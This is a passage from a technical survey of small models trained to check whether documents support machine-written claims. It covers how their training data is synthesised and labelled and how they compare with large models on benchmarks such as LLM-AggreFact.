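*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) chooses the kind of error in advance, which the recipes above leave largely to chance. Models first write a short passage that a document supports. A model then introduces one error of a specified type and explains each change as it makes it. The six types are wrong actions or relations, wrong people or things, wrong circumstances such as time or place, confused references, false connections between events, and information from outside the document. Nine editing strategies produce these errors. One turns a forecast into a fact, so a company that "forecast growth" becomes one that grew. Another shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue", which is a different figure.

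Each passage yields nine examples with errors and one without. The student learns to name the type of error, quote the evidence, explain the problem and correct it. Bai and colleagues also trained a student on the same examples with only two labels, error or no error. This second student did clearly worse on average across six benchmarks, even though they require only a yes-or-no verdict.

*MiniCheck* argues against this approach. Earlier developers trained checkers on fixed error types, such as swapped names and negated sentences, which they had observed in older summarization models. Newer models make different errors, and a checker trained on the old types may miss them. Bai and colleagues reply that their typology covered about 99% of the errors in a manual analysis of 2,250 machine-written summaries, and that developers can add new types as they appear. But the typology may not cover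 errors in other kinds of text so thoroughly, and a category as broad as "wrong circumstances" can include errors that none of the nine strategies would produce.

The benchmark results do not settle the argument, because scores depended more on the choice of student model than on which of the two recipes was used. On the six yes-or-no benchmarks, Bai and colleagues' data raised the average macro F1 of Qwen3-8B from 72.5 to 83.7, higher than MiniCheck's 81.4. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same data gave only 77.5, lower than the 79.4 of ClearCheck, which uses the same Llama model.

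A student may also learn patterns specific to the model that wrote the errors in its training data. Bai and colleagues therefore built a second test set in which a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote all the errors. Their students' balanced accuracy across the error types fell from 91–92% to about 81%. OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, also fell, from 61% to 45%. The new test set was evidently harder, or its labels were less reliable, so the students' drop is not clear evidence of overfitting.

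### Adapting to a particular subject

General training data may not prepare a checker for specialized documents such as company accounts. In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) created 14,304 examples from financial reports to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. A model extracts numerical claims from the reports. To make a claim unsupported, the pipeline edits the report by removing the evidence, changing a value, assigning a figure to the wrong year or company, or inserting a contradiction. In one example, the claim gives Lockheed Martin's retained earnings for 2020 as $21,636 million. The edited balance sheet still shows that figure, but an added sentence says that an audit adjustment changed it to $21,500 million. Labeling the claim "unsupported" assumes that the added sentence overrides the table.

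Two further steps produce supported examples. One rewords the claim, and the other condenses the report to its relevant parts. Rewording was especially important, since a student trained without the reworded claims accepted only 53% of the supported claims in the test set, compared with 85% when trained on the full data. Part of that drop may be due to the smaller share of supported examples in training. Leaving out either the examples with removed evidence or those with changed values made almost no difference.

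Accuracy rose from 72% to 87% on Sharma and colleagues' own test data, but only from 69% to 76% and from 59% to 63% on two outside sets of financial claims. More than half of the improvement on their own data therefore depended on the test examples coming from the same pipeline as the training data.

Leemann, Petridis and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-GDA*, automate the adaptation. They assume that the developer has documents and claims from the new subject but no labels, apart from a validation set that can be as small as 30 examples. A language model writes new claims about each document in the style of the existing ones, some supported and some not, as instructed. A teacher, here AlignScore, estimates the probability r that the document supports each claim. The procedure then varies the claims by paraphrasing them, filling in words it has blanked out, or deleting a sentence. Each change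 might alter the correct verdict, so the estimate needs updating:

r′ = r × t + (1 − r) × (1 − t)

Here t is the teacher's estimate that the original claim implies the new one. If r is 0.9 and t is 0.95, the new estimate is 0.86, and a second change with the same t lowers it to 0.82. The last term is questionable because it counts the new claim as supported when the original claim is unsupported and does not imply it, although the new claim may be just as unfounded.

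Finally, the procedure selects claims that resemble the real ones, that have fairly certain labels, and that the student currently gets wrong. The last two criteria conflict, because a wrong label also makes the student appear mistaken. Leemann and colleagues measured the results by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a checker scores a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. Their best student improved from 0.708 to 0.878 on average across four datasets, compared with 0.885 for training on human labels. Most of the gain came from the first step, since training on the language model's original claims already gave 0.858. Adding variations without careful selection lowered this to 0.835. The adapted checker works for only one subject, so a developer has to repeat the procedure for each new subject.

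### Who decides the label

All these recipes save human labour by letting a model, or the procedure itself, decide the verdict.

| Recipe | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| *MiniCheck*, claim-to-document | The sentence left out, with GPT-4 screening the result |
| *MiniCheck*, document-to-claim | GPT-4's judgement of each fact |
| Lei and colleagues | The link removed, or the answer key of an existing question set |
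| Seo and colleagues | The article withheld or detail changed; the large model also writes the answers |
| Bai and colleagues | The type of error requested |
| Sharma and colleagues | The type of edit, provided two other models agree |
| Leemann and colleagues | The verdict requested, filtered by the teacher's estimate |

Lei and colleagues argue that a student can surpass the model that wrote its data if that model does not also judge the labels. But a label based on a deletion is correct only if the deletion removed the information completely. MiniCheck's developers found that more than half of their reduced articles were unusable for this reason. Lei and colleagues have GPT-4o remove a relation from the whole document, which should fail less often than leaving out one sentence, but the document may still mention the relation in passing. A student can also surpass a model that does judge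 its labels. Leemann and colleagues used AlignScore's estimates to filter their labels, and their best student still beat AlignScore on three of the four datasets.

Human checks suggest that the error rates vary widely. Three of MiniCheck's developers labelled 40 pairs from each method, then agreed on the correct answers. The automatic labels matched these answers for 80% of the claim-to-document pairs and 78% of the document-to-claim pairs, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The annotators' own labels, before they conferred, matched 85% and 88% on average. In *InFi-Check*, people confirmed 95% of the errors in a sample of 100 examples, but their task was easier because they could see the intended error and its explanation.

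The effect of wrong labels on the student depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong at random. The student cannot predict which ones, so it does best in training by scoring supported claims at 0.8 and unsupported ones at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, all its verdicts are then correct. Now suppose the teacher wrongly accepts 60% of the claims that assert a cause where the document reports only a sequence of events. If the student cannot predict which of these the teacher would accept, it does best in training by scoring them all at 0.6, and so it accepts every one. Real students' scores are less uniform than this, but the example explains how a student can be better than its teacher on average and worse on a particular kind of claim.

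Many of the disputed labels in MiniCheck's sample seem to depend on how much a reader may assume. For example, one claim said that a woman had lived with James Ballard in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge and later married him there. The article mentioned the couple living in the village only after the wedding. If the large model usually labels claims that need such assumptions as supported, the small checker will learn to do the same.

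Sharma and colleagues' two judge models agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, but requiring agreement does not remove the mistakes that models share. Keeping only the examples on which both agreed also removes many borderline cases, so the student model trains on fewer of the claims that are hardest to judge.

### Where the errors come from

Most of the errors in these data are made by taking a claim and a document that match, then removing a piece of evidence or changing a detail. The main exception is *Auto-GDA*, in which a language model is instructed to write unsupported claims from scratch. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real misstatements in financial reports are often subtler than their edits, and can involve a slanted account or an omission that matters only in context. Similarly, *MiniCheck* excludes two existing benchmarks from its test data because a model had inserted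 the errors deliberately, which made them unnatural.

None of the errors in the training data comes from a policy trained to pass the checker. During reinforcement learning, the unsupported claims that become more common are the ones the checker misses, and they need not resemble a correct claim with a detail changed. Among the human-written data, the ANLI examples come closest, since a model got them wrong, but it was an earlier model, not the student. Leemann and colleagues select claims that their student gets wrong, but the model that writes the claims is not rewarded for those mistakes, and the selection runs for only one or two rounds before the student's training begins.

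## How well small checkers score when they are given the documents

A trained small checker takes a document and a claim and returns a score. In an example from Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, the document describes students gathering in a school library to study for their final exams. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a checker with 7 billion parameters, answers "Yes" to the claim that the students are preparing for an examination and "No" to the claim that they are on vacation.

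### From score to verdict

MiniCheck-FT5, the best of the original MiniCheck models, has 770 million parameters and outputs "1" if the documents support a claim or "0" if they don't. Its score is the probability it assigns to "1", and a claim counts as supported if the score is above 0.5. According to *MiniCheck*, most checkers' scores are close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold slightly changes few verdicts.

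Small models have short input limits, so MiniCheck-FT5 cuts a long document into chunks of about 500 words, splitting only between sentences. It scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score. If the scores for three chunks are 0.08, 0.91 and 0.12, the claim scores 0.91 and the verdict is "supported". The same rule applies when there are several documents.

Keeping the highest score prevents the checker from combining evidence from different chunks. If an article gives the old capacity of the Tijuana Stadium at the beginning and mentions the renovation 800 words later, no single chunk shows that the stadium holds 3,000 people. Using the highest score also gives the checker another chance to accept an unsupported claim with every chunk. If it wrongly accepted 5% of unsupported claims on each chunk, and these errors were independent, it would accept about 19% of them after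 four chunks. The real increase is probably smaller, because most chunks have little to do with the claim, which makes it easy to reject.

### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

MiniCheck's developers assembled LLM-AggreFact from ten existing datasets and later added RAGTruth. People had labelled every claim by comparing it with a document. If a dataset had a label for partial support, the developers counted those claims as unsupported.

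| Dataset | Source of the claims | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from four AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
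| LFQA | Answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields | 3,702 | 20% |
| REVEAL | Steps in language models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from answers to search queries | 1,566 | 76% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences written by people | 358 | 69% |
| RAGTruth | Text that models wrote from retrieved documents | 16,371 | 8% |

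A system's overall score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracy on each dataset. RAGTruth therefore counts the same as WiCE, even though it contains more than half of the claims and WiCE contains 358.

Every system receives the same documents, so the benchmark does not test search. A search engine originally found the documents in several of the datasets, but checkers are not penalised for its mistakes. If it missed the evidence for a true claim, the correct verdict is "unsupported". The developers left out the human-labelled biographies from the FACTSCORE study because the annotators could have relied on different articles from the ones a retrieval program would supply, which would make many of their labels wrong for this task.

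### MiniCheck and GPT-4 in 2024

The first results, on the original ten datasets, brought small checkers level with the large models of early 2024.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of about 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
| Mistral Large | 73.4 | $90.20 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | $4.75 |

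All the large models received the same prompt, which called for a "yes" or "no" on whether the document substantiated everything in the claim. It included no worked examples and no instruction to reason first. GPT-4 was also used to help create about 40% of MiniCheck-FT5's training examples, so comparing the two is partly comparing a student model with its teacher. Claude and Mistral were not used to create the training data.

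The $0.24 is the cost of renting one graphics processor for 18 minutes at $0.80 an hour. It assumes the processor is never idle, whereas GPT-4's price covered all of its seller's costs and profit. GPT-4 can also be cheaper to use than the table shows. When it judged all the sentences of a summary in one call, checking the two TofuEval datasets cost $6.72 instead of $16.70, with almost the same accuracy, though this only works when the claims share a document.

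MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4 have similar averages, but their scores differ widely on some datasets. MiniCheck-FT5 was 7 points better than GPT-4 on ClaimVerify and 8 points worse on WiCE. The documents in both datasets average more than 1,600 words, so chunking alone cannot explain the difference. MiniCheck-FT5's lead over AlignScore shrank from 4.3 points to 2.9 when the developers tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, so part of that lead came from the threshold.

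The developers also tested whether checkers do better when a model first splits each claim into its separate facts, usually two to four. A claim passes only if every fact passes. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points while its cost doubled, and MiniCheck-FT5's score fell by 1.4. Splitting can expose a wrong detail in a long sentence, but it also gives the checker more chances to reject a correct claim. A checker that accepts 95% of supported facts would accept only 86% of supported claims with three facts, if its errors were independent. On AggreFact-CNN, where the claims average 58 words, splitting raised GPT-4's score from 66.7 to 70.1 but lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 4 points.

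Rewriting claims to stand alone left GPT-4's score unchanged and lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 0.6 points. The benchmark's documents already match the claims, so a checker can usually resolve a pronoun such as "she" from the document. A search engine doesn't have that document yet, so *MiniCheck* recommends keeping the rewriting step in systems that have to find documents.

### Larger students and new teachers

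Bespoke Labs, a company that curates training data, applied MiniCheck's two methods with a different teacher. The teacher, Llama-3.1-405B, is an open model with 405 billion parameters, and it wrote 7,000 examples with each method. The student, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, scored 77.4 across all eleven datasets, according to *Bespoke MiniCheck*, and took about 200 milliseconds per check. At that speed, one processor would finish the full test in about an hour and a half.

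*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which announced the public LLM-AggreFact ranking, placed a small checker first. The checker beat large models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2, which answered without worked examples. Neither model had written the checker's training data.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several students with their teachers. It tests them on HoVer, the set of multi-hop claims about Wikipedia, and on the version of LLM-AggreFact from which Seo and colleagues removed ambiguous and mislabelled examples. It reports macro F1, so its scores are not comparable with the balanced accuracies above.

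| Student | Parameters | Macro F1 | Teacher | Teacher's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCG | 435 million | 78.2 | GPT-4o | 76.1 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 80.1 | Llama-3.1-405B | 75.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 80.7 | Llama-3.1-405B | 75.8 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 86.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 |

Lei and colleagues trained the checker FactCG partly on chains of linked facts that GPT-4o helped to write. The rest of its 52,000 training examples came from ANLI and MiniCheck's data.

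Every student in the table beat its teacher, but the students had been trained on thousands of examples of the task. The teachers had only a written instruction to reason step by step and then label the claim attributable, not attributable or contradictory. When Si and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 82.5, well above FactCG's.

### How FaithLens was trained

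FaithLens, released in December 2025, writes its reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, then a verdict. Si and colleagues trained it in two stages from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored only 56.3 on the same test. They used documents and claims from FactCG's training data.

For the first stage, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think wrote the reasoning, explanation and verdict for 35,554 pairs of documents and claims. Three filters then removed about two thirds of the examples:

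- The first discarded 14,258 examples on which DeepSeek's verdict differed from the label in the dataset.
- The second tested whether the explanation made the untrained Llama model more confident of the correct label, and discarded 4,363 examples that failed.
- The third was meant to preserve variety. Si and colleagues sorted the examples into ten clusters and took the most central example of each as a test case. They kept an example only if showing it to Llama made the model more confident of the correct label on at least half of the test cases. This removed another 5,004.

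DeepSeek disagreed with 40% of the labels, which is more than its own mistakes are likely to explain, so some of the labels were probably wrong. The human check of MiniCheck's data also suggests this. The first filter therefore removes wrongly labeled claims, but also hard claims that DeepSeek misjudged.

The model learned to reproduce the remaining 11,929 examples. The second stage trained it by reinforcement learning on 16,714 multi-hop claims. It wrote seven answers for each claim, and each answer received one point for a correct verdict, one for the correct format, and one if its explanation led an untrained Llama model to the correct verdict. Training then raised the probability of the answers that scored above the average of the seven.

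Si and colleagues deliberately tested the explanations with a weak model. When they used DeepSeek instead, the explanations got worse, presumably because a strong model can reach the correct verdict even when the explanation is bad.

Both training stages contributed to FaithLens's score, which fell to 82.6 without reinforcement learning and to 83.4 without the first stage. A Llama model trained on all 52,000 examples with only the labels scored 79.1. The first stage uses the labels to filter examples and the second uses them to reward verdicts, so FaithLens does not simply copy DeepSeek's judgements. This may be why it outscored DeepSeek.

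FaithLens also scored slightly higher than much more expensive models that had no part in its training data.

| Model | Macro F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |

FaithLens leads GPT-5.2 by 0.3 points, or about four verdicts on 1,200 claims, which is too little to mean much. Its lead over o3 is more substantial, at about 50 verdicts. Here too, the large models answered without worked examples, and Si and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 or o3 with them. The instructions also differed. FaithLens had to decide whether the document substantiated everything in the claim, while the large models had to decide whether the document strongly implied it. A large model that followed its instruction exactly might accept some claims that the human annotators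 had rejected.

FaithLens costs about 150 times less than GPT-5.2, but only 12 times less than DeepSeek, which scored two points lower. It costs roughly four times as much per claim as MiniCheck-FT5 because it writes out its reasoning, and that difference matters for a reward that scores millions of claims. Both calculations assume $0.80 per processor-hour. A smaller version with 3 billion parameters, built on Qwen2.5, scored 83.4.

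Si and colleagues repeated the claim-splitting experiment, using GPT-4.1 to split the claims. None of the ten systems' scores changed by more than half a point.

Other small checkers that reason before giving a verdict have since appeared. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained compact checkers on model-written examples of brief step-by-step reasoning followed by a one-word verdict, using a single pass on one graphics processor. In January 2026, Bai and colleagues still described MiniCheck as the state of the art among checkers that give only a verdict.

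### The leaderboard in late 2026

Newer specialized models, most of them larger, have overtaken Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the public leaderboard. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) list the six highest-scoring systems as of 15 November 2026 and compare them with their own commercial product. The table also includes Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B for reference.

| System | Parameters | Balanced accuracy, 11 datasets |
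|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | three models combined | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | undisclosed | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | undisclosed | 78.5 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4 |

The six leading models are "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. Bespoke Labs makes the two nimble models. The smaller one is closest in size to Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and scores only 0.4 points higher. FaithLens is missing from the ranking because Si and colleagues tested it only on the cleaned data.

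The differences between the top scores are mostly noise. Hobbs and Hinson calculate a 95% confidence interval of 78.5 to 80.5 for their own score, which includes the scores of the next four systems. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall average by 0.08 points, more than the 0.06 points separating GauntletScore from nimble-v4-max.

Hobbs and Hinson also tested a large general-purpose model on 2,992 of the claims. It read each claim once, with a single instruction, and scored 79.6. Two commercial decision models scored 78.7 and 77.8 on the same claims. Hobbs and Hinson do not name any of the three models, so it is unclear whether the large model was used to train either of the others.

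The 2024 benchmark did not include RAGTruth, on which most systems do well, so a comparison with that year's results has to leave it out. On the original ten datasets, the large model averages 78.7, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4 in 2024. The best specialized model averages 78.4, compared with 74.7 for MiniCheck-FT5. Both kinds of model have improved by three or four points, and the gap between them is still within the margin of error. But the best specialized model now has 27 billion parameters, while MiniCheck-FT5 has 770 million. The 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4 averages 76.7, two points behind the large model.

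Combining small models without special training for the task narrows but does not close the gap with large models. Hobbs and Hinson cite RAIM, a system that pools the verdicts of ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. On eight benchmarks, it came within about 2.9 points of a leading large model at about one sixty-fourth of the price.

Scores on ExpertQA have hardly changed since 2024. That year, GPT-4 scored 59.2 and MiniCheck-FT5 scored 59.0, while the six leaders in 2026 score between 59.0 and 60.6. Since neither larger models nor two years of development have made a difference, the dataset is probably the cause, and wrong or disputable labels are one likely explanation. On Seo and colleagues' cleaned version of ExpertQA, GPT-5.2 and FaithLens both reach a macro F1 of about 80 or higher.

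## Small models that also extract the claims or do without search

The checkers tested on LLM-AggreFact rely on other programs for claim extraction and search. VeriFastScore extracts the claims itself. Other student models are trained on labels that a large model produced using web search, and then run without search.

### One pass over a whole answer

VeriFastScore is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its teacher, VeriScore, extracts claims sentence by sentence and then searches for each claim. VeriFastScore's pipeline searches before extracting claims, so it uses each sentence of the answer as a Google query and joins the resulting snippets into one text of about 4,000 tokens. The model reads this text with the answer, then lists the claims with a verdict on each.

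Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore on about 9,000 answers containing about 160,000 claims. VeriScore extracted the claims and produced the verdicts. Nearly half of the answers came from the development of VeriScore, and GPT-4o and four small open models generated the rest in response to prompts likely to elicit facts.

The student was first trained on the evidence VeriScore had found by searching for each claim. In a second stage, 40% of the evidence came from searches for whole sentences, which is how the student gets its evidence in use. This stage raised from 51% to 66% the share of VeriScore's claims that the student both extracted and gave the same verdict. But the training verdicts were still based on VeriScore's original evidence, and for about 40% of claims the sentence searches returned none of the same web pages. Some examples may therefore have trained the student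 to accept claims that the text it was given didn't support.

The labels are also noisy. In one published example, an answer says that the legacy of Magna Carta continues to inspire efforts towards justice, freedom and governance worldwide. VeriScore split this into three claims and labelled the ones about justice and governance "supported" and the one about freedom "unsupported".

Rajendhran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the same task, with three worked examples in the prompt. It missed 71% of VeriScore's claims and found no checkable claim in 29% of the answers. They attribute this to the difficulty of extracting claims, resolving pronouns and weighing noisy evidence all at once. Missing claims was the main problem, since GPT-4o agreed with VeriScore on about 70% of the claims it did find, compared with 79% for the student. Their conclusion that prompting cannot solve the task may no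 longer hold, because newer models extract claims much better without being trained to do so.

### Agreement, speed and errors

On 4,083 test answers, the student gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of the claims VeriScore extracted, gave a different verdict on 18%, and failed to extract 15%. VeriScore was wrong in some of the disagreements. One answer included the statement that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore turned this into the claim that "navigating a rainforest" can lead to sudden rainstorms, and rejected it. The student extracted the claim correctly and accepted it.

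The two systems' scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.33 between GPT-4o and VeriScore. The score is a version of F1@K in which recall counts every extracted claim, including unsupported ones, so part of the student's correlation comes from finding the right number of claims. Unsupported claims can also raise an answer's score. If K is 20, an answer with ten supported claims scores 67%, and adding five unsupported ones raises that to 71%.

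Rajendhran and colleagues report that the student is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall, and 9.9 times as fast excluding retrieval time. Their average times give a smaller speed-up of 4.5 times, from 104 seconds per answer with VeriScore to 23 with the student. The higher figures may be averages of the speed-ups for individual answers. Searching takes 59% of the student's time and costs about one cent per answer. The searches alone would cost around $2,100 for a training run with about 200,000 answers, like that of Li and colleagues.

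The first author checked 401 of the student's claims, from 21 answers, against the evidence. None of the claims was invented, but about 10% lacked details needed to check them. The student left out claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of those it took claims only from the last few sentences. About 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong, and 76% of these errors were false accepts. The evidence often mentioned the right person or subject but was about a different time or place.

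To save more time, Rajendhran and colleagues trained a model to score the whole answer without listing any claims, intending to use it as a reward for reinforcement learning. They abandoned this model after it reached 75% accuracy on its training data but only 45% on the test data. The published model still writes out every claim, which they consider too slow for reinforcement learning. Its developers, NGRAM at UMD and Lambda Labs, advise in the documentation against using it without retrieved evidence and recommend adding human review if it guides the training of other models.

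### Ranking models and ranking answers

Rajendhran and colleagues used both checkers to rank 12 language models, each answering the same 100 prompts. The correlation between the two checkers' average scores for each model was 0.94, higher than the 0.80 for single answers because averaging removes much of the error.

Suppose VeriScore's scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the student's score is VeriScore's score plus an independent random error. A correlation of 0.80 then implies that the error has a standard deviation of 15 points:

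20 / √(20² + 15²) = 20 / 25 = 0.80

Averaging over 100 answers reduces the standard deviation of the error to 15/√100, or 1.5 points. The student will almost never reverse the order of two models whose average VeriScore scores are 70 and 60, but it will put two single answers with those scores in the wrong order about 32% of the time.

The correlation of 0.94 is also uncertain. With only 12 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.98. The closed models also scored clearly higher than the open ones, so a checker that separated the two groups would get a high correlation even if it ranked the models within each group poorly.

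Reinforcement learning uses the scores of single answers to the same prompt, not the averages that make a ranking of models reliable. Even the correlation of 0.80 may be too optimistic for this purpose, because it includes differences between easy and hard prompts, which don't help in choosing between two answers to one prompt. However, if the student makes the same mistake on both answers, it cancels out. Random errors only slow training down because they average out over many prompts, but errors that consistently favour one kind of claim don't average out.

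### A student that chooses when to search

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide when to search. Their best version uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It extracts the claims, groups those about the same subject, and rates its confidence in each. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it makes one search for the group and writes a short summary of the results, which it can also use for later claims. The small model learned from 1,447 demonstrations that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct claims and verdicts.

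Zheng and colleagues tested several systems on VeriFastScore's test data, which VeriScore labelled, and on human-labelled answers from Wan and colleagues' FaStFact study. The false-accept rate is the share of unsupported claims that a system marked as supported.

| System | Searches per answer | Macro F1, VeriScore's labels | False accepts | Macro F1, human labels | False accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
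| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0 | 49.5 | 89% | 54.3 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.1 | 69% | 72.2 | 42% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4 | 55% | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 38% | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4 | 42% | 74.1 | 36% |

VeriFastScore did better on the human labels than its teacher, VeriScore, so copying VeriScore did not make it less accurate. The comparison is rough because it covers only claims worded similarly to a claim in the reference list. When VeriScore was rerun on GPT-4.1 with new searches, it also did poorly against labels from its own earlier run, which suggests that its verdicts change considerably between runs.

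Without search, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model accepted about nine in ten unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on the human labels, presumably because it stores more facts in its parameters. Its higher false-accept rate on VeriScore's labels is partly misleading, because VeriScore rejects many true claims that it finds no evidence for.

EAVer uses its confidence ratings to skip searches for confident groups. When Zheng and colleagues removed this rule, the student searched nearly twice as often but accepted almost exactly the same share of unsupported claims. The student's verdicts matched the labels for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence ones and 80% of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects, for which a broad search returns confusing results. For example, Einstein received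 the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so a page about the prize may mention both years.

### Probes that learn from search results

The students that need the least compute to run use no search. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag wrong entities, such as names, dates and citations, while a language model is still writing. They chose entities rather than whole claims because an entity occupies a definite stretch of text, while a checker can extract a claim only once the sentence is complete.

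To create the training data, Obeso and colleagues had five open models (7 to 70 billion parameters) answer thousands of questions that call for specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated. The team trained the probes for the two main models, both from the Llama family, on about 25,000 labelled answers.

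As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The simpler probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h, taken from a layer near the end, by a learned weight. It adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains the weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. An error may lie in only some of an entity's tokens, such as the final digits in "born in 2002", so training increasingly rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token of a wrong entity.

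A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the language model's earlier layers, which can change what the model writes. In one test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's 36% of the time. Penalizing changes to the model's output raised this to 53% and hardly affected detection.

The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, here the probability that a wrong entity gets a higher score than a correct one. The last column shows the share of wrong entities the LoRA probe catches when it also flags 10% of the correct ones. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ.

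| Test | Semantic entropy, AUC | Linear probe, AUC | LoRA probe, AUC | LoRA probe, errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The linear probe adds almost no computation to generating the text. If 20 of the 100 entities in a long answer were wrong, the LoRA probe would catch about 14 of them and also flag eight of the 80 correct ones. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long text than those trained on long answers.

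Except on TriviaQA and MATH, these scores measure agreement with Claude's labels. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The probes are also less suited to detecting false relations between real entities. For example, if an answer says that a treaty failed because a senator opposed it, the treaty and the senator may both be real but the explanation false. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues still consider relational errors the main limitation of their approach.

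Other papers report similar results with probes. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* tests probes on models with up to 405 billion parameters and reports accuracy competitive with methods that need up to 100 times as much computation. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

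### What a model can tell without searching

A checker without search or documents can draw on the facts stored in its parameters and on uncertainty. If an answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the claim conflicts with the model's stored association between the tower and Paris. If a model makes up a birth year for an obscure footballer, many other years would have been almost as likely, and its hidden states may reflect this. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) provides evidence for a similar division. It finds that the signal of truthfulness depends mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer when a model has the relevant knowledge, and comes from patterns in the answer itself when it doesn't.

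Obeso and colleagues found that probes also work on text written by other models, with an AUC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text written by larger models. This fits the idea that stored facts matter, since a small model may lack the facts to confirm what a larger one writes. The probes also detect errors that the model doesn't report when asked. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether sentences in their own long answers contained hallucinations, the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.68.

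In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with search. Their probe, INTRA, combines the hidden states of a model's middle layers. They trained it on claims from one dataset and tested it on nine. For comparison, they gave each underlying model five Google snippets per claim and asked it for a verdict.

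| Underlying model | INTRA, no search, AUC | Same model with search, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.728 | 0.782 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.695 | 0.765 |

INTRA used about a twentieth of the computing time but matched search on only one of the three models. GPT-4.1, also without search, reached 0.84, so a larger store of facts helped more than five snippets did. Most of the nine datasets date from 2023 or earlier and the small models from 2024 or later, so the comparison hardly tests claims about events after the models' training, for which search should matter most.

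### Recent events and confident errors

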